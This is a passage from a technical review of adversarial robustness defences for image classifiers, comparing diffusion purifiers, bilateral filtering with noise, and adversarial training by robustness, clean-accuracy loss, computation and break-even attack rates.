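Generated images are a hard test of Nie and colleagues' claim that purification protects against unforeseen threats, because a purifier moves its input towards more probable images and generated images are already probable. The AdvDiff attack uses a diffusion model to create a new picture of a requested class, steering each step towards an image that the classifier gets wrong.

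Dai and colleagues, whose purifier blurs the image and then restores detail, tested AdvDiff against their own method and four earlier diffusion purifiers. The earlier purifiers kept 22–27% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 25–27% on ImageNet. Theirs kept 34% on CIFAR-10 and 42% on ImageNet, or 38% and 43% after fine-tuning. All of them had over 91% accuracy on images generated without AdvDiff's steering. Some of the errors may have occurred because steering produced images that no longer show the requested class. A second attack, which edits a real photograph with a diffusion model, did much less damage: the earlier purifiers kept 59–62% accuracy on ImageNet, within about ten points of their clean accuracy.

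Simple filters should do badly against colour attacks because, as explained earlier, blurring leaves a uniform shift unchanged. The benchmarks don't help in judging purifiers. *MultiRobustBench*, like Croce and colleagues' leaderboard, accepts only networks without randomness, and all 16 of its entries are defences based on training.

A certificate covers a precisely defined set of changes, and most unforeseen changes fall outside it. Brightening a CIFAR-10 image by 5% of the full range changes each value by 0.05, which gives an ℓ2 length of 0.05 × √3,072 ≈ 2.8. Hu and colleagues report CIFAR-10 results only for radii up to 0.42. On a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, the same brightening has a length of about 19. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel produces a change of similar length if neighbouring values differ by about 0.05. The network may well classify all these images correctly,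 but the certificate doesn't guarantee it.

Tests of native designs rarely go beyond ℓ∞ attacks, ℓ2 attacks and random damage, such as the blur, fog and frost that Habibi and colleagues tried. Kaufmann and colleagues found that accuracy on such damage tracks accuracy on the unoptimised versions of their attacks, while the optimised versions behave more like norm-limited attacks. A proper test would attack the oscillating network with optimised warping, fog and colour shifts.

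The closest available evidence comes from undefended networks. ConvNeXt-V2 differs from its predecessor in a normalisation layer and in self-supervised pre-training. At the largest size Kaufmann and colleagues compared, ConvNeXt-V2 had 19.1% accuracy on unforeseen attacks and its predecessor had 10.6%. The comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed to the gain.

### Whether a defence can overfit to attacks it never sees

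Adversarial training fits the attack it trains on, and this overfitting explains the falling scores at 16/255 and 32/255 in Kang and colleagues' experiment. Advocates of filters, purifiers and native designs often point this out, and also argue that a defence which never sees an attack can't overfit to one.

A defence can overfit to an attack through its design, even if it was never trained on that attack. The evolutionary search by Valentim and colleagues, for example, overfitted to FGSM through its choice of candidates, although none of them were trained on an attack. Designers of purifiers choose the amount of noise, and designers of filters choose the window size, by testing settings against particular attacks. Those choices can also overfit, but should do so less because they involve far fewer adjustable numbers.

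Avoiding overfitting to an attack doesn't make a network robust either. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal consider a defender whose S(x) contains only the clean image. The feature variation over S is then always zero, so it can't limit the variation over any larger set unless the network's design does. A Lipschitz-bounded network limits it for changes that are small in ℓ2. An ordinary ResNet-50 has no such limit, and it scores 1.6% on the unforeseen attacks even though it hasn't overfitted to any attack.

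Even the most overfitted network that Kang and colleagues tested, trained at 32/255, scored 31.8 on unforeseen attacks, compared with 23.2 for their best network without adversarial training. That network used AugMix, which mixes random distortions into the training images. It had higher clean accuracy than the overfitted network, 95.1% compared with 70.8%, but it had trained on all of ImageNet. DINOv2's results suggest that enough data and scale can close the gap on average, but at ℓ∞ 4/255 it is still about a quarter as accurate as the adversarially trained ViT-base.

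## What smoothing, filtering and retraining cost, alone and combined

Most images a classifier receives aren't attacks, so a defence is worthwhile only if its protection outweighs the accuracy it loses on ordinary images. It also takes extra computation, either once during training or for every prediction. The accuracy loss and computation vary so much between defences that the most robust system isn't always the best one to use.

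### Clean accuracy lost to adversarial training

Papers on adversarial training usually report a robust network's clean accuracy, but rarely how accurate the same network would be after ordinary training. In July 2026, Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of 186 adversarially trained models on the RobustBench leaderboard with two baselines. The first is the best ordinary model listed on Papers with Code, a site that collects published results. The second is an ordinary model of the same architecture, which comes closer to isolating the effect of adversarial training.

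That second model was often hard to find. Bunzel looked up published accuracies by hand and found an exact match for 90 of the 186 models. For another 94, the reference is a related design, or proxy, and two have no match. The table gives the average gap in percentage points.

| Setting | Models | Average clean accuracy (%) | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to matched architecture | Exact matches only |
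|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49 | −12.01 | −7.59 | −7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79 | −7.71 | −3.50 | −4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61 | −29.47 | −17.47 | −13.96 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12 | −17.88 | −8.52 | −8.52 |

Against matched architectures, adversarial training therefore costs 3.5 to 17.5 points on average, or 4.0 to 14.0 points if only exact matches count.

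The largest of these figures is probably too high. The top CIFAR-100 model has 75.13% clean accuracy, which Bunzel puts 20.21 points below that of its proxy. That implies the proxy has 95.34% accuracy, which is its accuracy on CIFAR-10, a much easier dataset. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 has 80.75% accuracy on CIFAR-100, less than six points higher than the top model. The exact matches avoid this problem, but CIFAR-100 has only ten.

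Other choices probably make the gap look too small. On CIFAR-10, the proxy for WideResNet-70-16 has 95.34% accuracy, below the 96.0% of the smaller WideResNet-28-10. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models in the ℓ∞ setting also trained on extra data, which most of the matched ordinary networks did not have. On ImageNet, Bunzel used reference models trained with an older recipe, although better ones exist for the same architectures.

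The gap has narrowed over time. The average clean accuracy of the robust ImageNet models rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 86.99% to 91.42%.

### Whether the loss is inherent

Tsipras and colleagues made the best-known argument that making a classifier robust must reduce its accuracy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) summarises it as a theorem about weak features, which together make a classifier accurate but which an attacker can reverse.

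In the earlier example with one strong feature and 3,072 weak ones, suppose the strong feature matches the label (+1 or −1) 95% of the time and each weak feature averages 0.05 times the label. An attacker who can move every weak feature by 0.1 can shift the weak features' average on a +1 example from +0.05 to −0.05. The strong feature is usually still +1, so the attacked example looks exactly like a clean −1 example whose strong feature is wrong.

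No classifier can label both the clean and the attacked example correctly, and the attacked one is 19 times as common. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% accuracy under this attack. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack. More data and larger networks don't help, because the two kinds of example have the same distribution.

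This proves that a trade-off is unavoidable in some classification problems, but not that it is unavoidable for photographs. That would require the same kind of overlap, with many attacked images of cats indistinguishable from clean images of dogs. Bartoldson and colleagues judged about 7% of attacked CIFAR-10 test images invalid at 8/255, so some overlap exists, but people can still recognise most attacked images.

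Nakkiran blames the simplicity of the classifier instead. For a particular problem, Nakkiran proved that every linear classifier satisfies

(error under attack) + (clean error)^γ ≥ 1

for some positive γ. If γ were ½, a linear classifier with 1% clean error would have at least 90% error under attack. Nakkiran's point is that a more complex classifier can escape this limit.

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, extend the same idea to two-class problems in which the classifier can have any shape. They compare the ideal boundary, which belongs to the best classifier for clean data, with the one adversarial training would find. For an ℓ2 attacker with budget ε, the greatest distance between the two is at most a constant times ε if the ideal boundary is smooth, and a constant times √ε if it has corners. The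 robust classifier therefore approaches the ideal one as ε shrinks. The loss of clean accuracy shrinks even faster than the distance, because the images on which the classifiers disagree lie near the ideal boundary, where the two classes are almost equally likely.

The theorem guarantees little for real images, though. In the smooth case its constant grows in proportion to the number of inputs, and 3,072 × 8/255 is already about 96, where each value runs only from 0 to 1. A finite-data version, also proved by Morris and colleagues, needs at least about (1/ε)^(1.5d) examples for d inputs, which is more than 10^6,900 images for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. A real network should need far fewer, because photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, but the theorem doesn't give a figure for that case.

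Experiments give better support for the view that a shortage of data causes much of the loss. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) describes a widely accepted explanation that adversarial training produces more complicated boundaries, which generalise less well to new images. More training images should then help, and *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) cites work in which extra unlabelled images improved the trade-off. On RobustBench, the record CIFAR-10 network, which trained on generated images, beats Mądry and colleagues' network by 6.5 points on clean images and by almost 30 under attack. Both figures could not have risen so much together if the whole loss were inherent.

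Pang and colleagues argued in 2022 that the usual definition of robustness makes networks too smooth, because it requires the same label for every allowed version of an image, including versions that no longer clearly show the original object. They proposed that a network's probabilities should change wherever the true probabilities change. For example, if an attack makes a picture of a horse look half like a dog, the network should give an uncertain answer.

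At a budget of 8/255, a small part of the loss in ordinary accuracy may well be inherent, and another part may come from how robustness is defined. The steady gains from better data and larger networks suggest that much of the rest is avoidable. A firmer estimate would require comparing the robust network with an ordinary one trained on the same generated images, since those images might improve the ordinary network's accuracy too.

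### Paying during training or at every prediction

Ten-step adversarial training takes about nine times as much computation per image as ordinary training, but the finished network runs just as fast. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026), Stalder, Grewe and colleagues trained robust CIFAR-10 networks with and without a filter. A WideResNet-28-10 took about seven days on four consumer GPUs, and a larger WideResNet-82-12 took about 20 days on eight workstation GPUs.

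Purification needs no adversarial training, but it adds computation for every image. The table converts the timings that Nguyen and colleagues measured on ImageNet to a million images on one H100 processor.

| Purifier | Denoising steps | Seconds per image | Days per million images |
|---|---|---|---|
| NADD | 29 | 1.08 | 12.5 |
| DiffPure | 100 | 4.13 | 48 |
| Lee and Kim, one run | 200 | 15.88 | 184 |
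| Lee and Kim, eight runs | 620 | 46.98 | 544 |

A purifier can make sense for a hospital that classifies a few hundred scans a day, but because it runs on every image, a photo-sharing site would soon spend more on purification than on retraining its classifier.

Purifiers also lose clean accuracy as their noise increases. *ADBM* varied DiffPure's noise on CIFAR-10 and attacked it at ℓ∞ 8/255. Increasing the noising steps from 100 to 150 raised robust accuracy from 42.16% to 49.02% but lowered clean accuracy from 92.38% to 87.89%.

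### When a filter weakens a robust network

Adding a filter to an adversarially trained network can make the network easier to attack, even though the two defenses work on different parts of the system.

In *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) placed three learned denoisers in front of a CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES. The network alone had 44.10% robust accuracy. With the denoisers, accuracy fell to between 16.35% and 18.51% when AutoAttack was run on the combined system at ℓ∞ 8/255.

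These denoisers had learned to remove attacks aimed at the classifier alone. A denoiser is also a neural network, so an attacker can exploit its sensitivity to enlarge a perturbation. In one test, denoising increased the average ℓ1 distance between attacked images and the originals from 7.51 to 18.68. Zhou and colleagues then trained a denoiser on attacks against the whole system. This brought accuracy back to 43.25%, still slightly below that of the network without a denoiser.

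Defences that run an optimisation on each input have a similar record. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-examined nine of them on CIFAR-10. Some clean the image, and others adjust the network or its internal signals. The tests below used an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, except the one marked.

| Defence | Time per prediction | Reported (%) | Re-tested (%) | Underlying network alone (%) |
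|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | 2× | 57.76 | 52.2 | 53.9 |
| Alfarra and colleagues | 8× | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 |
| Hwang and colleagues | 40× | 52.65 | 43.8 | 49.3 |
| Wu and colleagues | 46× | 65.70 | 61.0 | 63.0 |
| Mao and colleagues | 407× | 63.83 | 58.4 | 59.4 |
| Qian and colleagues | 4× | 65.07 | 12.6 | 7.7 |
| Chen and colleagues (2/255) | 59× | 34.5 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| Yoon and colleagues | 176× | 69.71 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
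| Shi and colleagues | 518× | 51.02 | 3.7 | 0.0 |

The networks in the first five rows were already robust. None became more robust, and four became less so. Only Yoon and colleagues' purifier produced a large gain. It was applied to an undefended network, made each prediction take 176 times as long, and still left the network far less robust than adversarial training does.

### Noise and bilateral filtering together

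Stalder and colleagues have a more promising combination. They add random noise to each image, then apply a bilateral filter many times, during both training and use. They expect each step to stop attacks that the other misses.

Their theory starts from the region around an image where the network gives a wrong label but a person would not. They fix the region's volume and ask which shape would most help an attacker.

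An ideal filter shrinks every departure from the clean image. If it shrinks departures to a quarter of their size, an attack at the edge of the perturbation budget ends up a quarter of that distance from the image. The attack can then succeed only if the wrongly labelled region extends that close to the image. A region of fixed volume gets closest when it is a long, thin filament pointing towards the image.

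Noise works well against a filament because it usually pushes the image back out after an attacker has placed it inside. If the filament is a tenth as wide as the noise's standard deviation, the image stays inside only about 4% of the time, even counting only the noise in one direction across the filament. Noise works badly against a thick ball at the edge of the budget, because the image can move some distance and still be inside. The filter works best against such a ball. A region that beats both defences must be thick and also reach close to the original image, which takes more volume.

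The theory assumes an ideal filter that leaves clean images untouched, which no real filter does. It also assumes that the wrongly labelled region stays the same under each defence, but Stalder and colleagues retrained the network with each defence, which changes the region. Their experiments can show that the combination works, but it is hard to tell from them whether the theory explains why.

The main experiment used an EfficientNet-B0 trained on CIFAR-10 without adversarial examples. The noise had a variance of 0.032 (a standard deviation of about 46/255), and the filter was applied ten times. The ℓ∞ limit was 0.03, just under 8/255. The first attack was ten-step APGD, and the second was 50-step PGD with EoT.

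| Preprocessing | Clean (%) | APGD, ℓ∞ 0.03 (%) | PGD with EoT, ℓ∞ 0.03 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Bilateral filter | 69.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Noise | 68.5 | 25.5 | 12.0 |
| Noise, then filter | 67.9 | 36.5 | 18.9 |
| Filter, then noise | 67.5 | 28.1 | 15.1 |

Under APGD, the filter alone gains 0.8 points and the noise alone 25.3, a total of 26.1, but together they gain about 36. Stalder and colleagues call this effect supralinear. It also appears under EoT, but accuracy is only about half as high as under APGD, so much of the protection measured under APGD came from that attack's poor handling of randomness. The EoT attack averaged over only two random draws per step, whereas AutoAttack-rand uses 20, so the 18.9% accuracy under EoT may still be too high.

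The undefended network's 74.5% clean accuracy is also low for CIFAR-10, on which Suresh and colleagues' ordinary EfficientNet-B0 reached over 91%. The effect may not hold in a better-trained network.

Applying the filter 50 times at test time raised accuracy to 47.3% under APGD and 30.8% under EoT. One-step adversarial training scored 48.1% and 40.3% in the same tests, with higher clean accuracy. Used alone, the filter is therefore less effective than even a low-compute form of adversarial training. JPEG compression scored below 1% under either attack.

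### Adding the preprocessor to adversarial training

Stalder and colleagues got their best results by adding the preprocessor to adversarially trained WideResNets. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, with attacks at ℓ∞ 8/255. The figures for the largest network without the preprocessor come from Bartoldson and colleagues.

| Network and generated images | Clean, without → with (%) | AutoAttack, without (%) | AutoAttack, with (%) | AutoAttack with EoT, with (%) |
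|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-4, 1 million | 87.44 → 86.32 | 58.28 | 67.24 | 62.36 |
| WideResNet-28-10, 1 million | 88.96 → 88.24 | 61.60 | 69.60 | 67.2 |
| WideResNet-28-10, 20 million | 90.12 → 90.52 | 64.40 | 73.08 | 70.9 |
| WideResNet-82-12, 150 million without, 50 million with | 93.04 → 90.12 | 71.41 | 74.32 | 73.00 |

The EoT column is the fairer test of a random defence. There, the WideResNet-28-10 with 20 million generated images gains 6.5 points, from 64.40% to 70.9%, with no loss of clean accuracy. But RobustBench lists 67.31% for the same network design and number of generated images, and the gain over that figure is only 3.6 points. Stalder and colleagues noticed that their networks fell short of published results but could not find the cause.

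Stalder and colleagues report that their largest network beats the previous record of 73.71% by 0.6 points, based on its ordinary AutoAttack score. Under EoT it scores 73.00%, slightly below the record, and its clean accuracy is 3.6 points lower than the record network's. It needed much less training, about 2.1 × 10²⁰ operations by their counting rule. That is roughly 15% of the record network's total, although they put the share at about 35%.

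The preprocessor takes very little computation, far less than a diffusion purifier. Eighty bilateral filters add about 0.3% to the computation a WideResNet-28-10 needs for a prediction.

### Signs of gradient masking

Random noise and repeated filtering can both obstruct an attacker's gradients, so Stalder and colleagues designed an adaptive attack, TABPDA, that computes gradients through the filters but leaves out the noise. They argue that because the noise averages to zero, the filtered noiseless image is the true average of the network's input, so the attacker can skip the sampling that EoT needs.

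The preprocessor still improved robustness under TABPDA. Across all of Stalder and colleagues' attacks on the two smaller WideResNets, it gained at least 5.5 points at the standard budget. The advantage grew at larger budgets under other attacks, but not under TABPDA. They therefore suspect that gradient masking by the bilateral filter accounts for some of the extra gain at those larger budgets, but they believe that a substantial part of the improvement is real.

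That belief is harder to accept because TABPDA is a relatively weak attack. The noise averages to zero, but a bilateral filter isn't linear, so its average output on noisy copies of an image can differ from its output on the noiseless image. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.18 makes two equal neighbouring pixels differ by about 0.25. With a range width of 0.1, the filter gives such a neighbour about 4% of the weight it would have without noise. TABPDA's gradients therefore come from a filter that smooths much more than the real one. In tests on another dataset, Imagenet10, TABPDA did less damage than PGD with EoT to every version of the network, including the undefended one.

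Testers could also fix the noise pattern in Stalder and colleagues' preprocessor, as Lucas and colleagues did with DiffPure, and run the full AutoAttack. If the gain remained, masking by random noise could not explain it, though masking by the filter still could. Adversarial examples transferred from a similar network without the filter would help test for that.

### The missing synergy on Imagenet10

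Stalder and colleagues repeated the first experiment on Imagenet10, which has ten ImageNet classes with 1,300 images each, using stronger noise and an ℓ∞ limit of 0.015, or about 4/255. Under APGD, the undefended network had 10.9% accuracy, the filter alone 27.0%, noise alone 38.2%, and noise followed by the filter 37.9%. If the separate gains had added up, the combination would have reached about 54%. Applying the filter before the noise gave 39.8%, a difference within the variation between runs.

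On this dataset, the filter gave no measurable benefit beyond that of the noise. Stalder and colleagues suggest that each method works so well alone that little is left to gain. That is hard to accept, because 38% is far below the clean accuracy of about 87%. Perhaps the stronger noise already removes whatever the filter would have removed, or perhaps the shapes of the wrongly labelled regions differ between datasets. So far, the evidence for the supralinear effect comes only from CIFAR-10.

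### The costs side by side

The table uses CIFAR-10 throughout. Training computation is per image, relative to ordinary training, and a "pass" is one run of a network on one image.

| Defence | Clean (%) | Score (%), budget and test | Training | Each prediction | Change to the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, ResNet-18 | 94.41 | 0; ℓ∞ 8/255, AutoAttack | 1 | One pass | None |
| 2 × 2 median filter | 89.29 | 56; ℓ∞ about 2/255, BIM, attacker unaware of filter | None | One pass and a filter | None |
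| Noise and 50 bilateral filters | 67.4 | 30.8; ℓ∞ 0.03, PGD with EoT | About 1 | One pass and 50 filters | Retrain |
| DiffPure | 92.38 | 42.16; ℓ∞ 8/255, gradient attack with EoT | None for the classifier, but needs a diffusion model | About 100 diffusion passes, then one pass | None |
| Adversarial training, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68 | 73.71; ℓ∞ 8/255, AutoAttack | About 9 | One pass | Retrain |
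| Adversarial training, noise and 80 filters, WideResNet-28-10 | 90.52 | 70.9; ℓ∞ 8/255, AutoAttack with EoT | About 9 | One pass, plus 0.3% | Retrain |
| Enlarged first layer | 83.09 | 55.14; ℓ∞ 1/255, AutoAttack | No attack steps | One pass | New layer, retrain |
| Oscillating neurons | 86.81 | 70.59; ℓ∞ 8/255, transfer from a ResNet-50 | No attack steps, but extra pre-training | One pass | New network |
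| Lipschitz-bounded network | 92.7 | 68.6; ℓ2 0.28, certified | No attack steps | One pass | New network |
| Randomised smoothing with a denoiser | 75.2 | 62.8; ℓ2 0.5, certified | Fine-tuning on noisy images | Up to 100,000 passes for a certificate | Fine-tune |

Only the median filter and DiffPure work without retraining the classifier. The median filter's protection is doubtful because it was tested against a weak attack that didn't account for the filter, and DiffPure requires a lot of computation. For anyone who can retrain the classifier, adversarial training provides the best-tested robustness, and it adds no computation per prediction for a network of the same size.

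### How many attacks make a robust model worthwhile

Suppose a share q of the inputs are adversarial examples. A model with clean accuracy C and robust accuracy R then has an overall accuracy of

(1 − q) · C + q · R

An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 has 96.0% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, but a white-box attack with perturbations of up to 8/255 can reduce the accuracy of such networks to about zero. Stalder and colleagues' adversarially trained version, without the preprocessor, has 90.12% accuracy on clean images and 64.40% under attack. If 1% of inputs are attacked, the ordinary network classifies 95.0% of all inputs correctly and the robust one 89.9%. If 10% are attacked, the ordinary network's accuracy falls to 86.4% and the robust one's to 87.5%.

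The robust network loses 5.88 points on each clean input and gains 64.40 on each attacked one. The two models are equally accurate when (1 − q) × 5.88 = q × 64.40, which gives

q = 5.88 / (5.88 + 64.40) ≈ 8.4%

The table repeats the calculation for other defences, with the same ordinary network as the alternative.

| Defence | Overall accuracy at q = 1% | At q = 10% | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
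| None | 95.0 | 86.4 | – |
| Adversarial training, WideResNet-28-10 | 89.9 | 87.5 | 8.4% |
| The same with noise and filters | 90.3 | 88.6 | 7.2% |
| DiffPure | 91.9 | 87.4 | 7.9% |
| Adversarial training, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.5 | 91.7 | 3.1% |

DiffPure breaks even at a slightly lower share of attacked inputs than the adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10, although it is much less robust, because it loses less clean accuracy. The record network's share of 3.1% is somewhat low because the ordinary network it is compared with is much smaller. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists 75.22% clean and 42.67% robust accuracy for the best adversarially trained network. That network breaks even with an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, which has 80.75% clean accuracy, when 11.5% of inputs are attacked. All these shares would be higher if a better attack lowered the robust accuracies.

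Few systems face attacks on 3% of their inputs, let alone 8%. But the calculation gives every mistake equal weight, and a successful attack often does more harm than an ordinary error. If it does k times as much harm, the break-even share for the first robust network becomes 5.88 / (5.88 + 64.40k), which is 0.9% when k = 10.

If one input in a thousand is attacked, the robust WideResNet-28-10 is better only if a successful attack does at least 91 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. For the record network, it must do about 31 times as much. A wrong tag in a photo album would hardly justify using either network, but accepting a forged document in an identity check might. The share of attacked inputs also depends on the defence, because people tend to repeat attacks that work.
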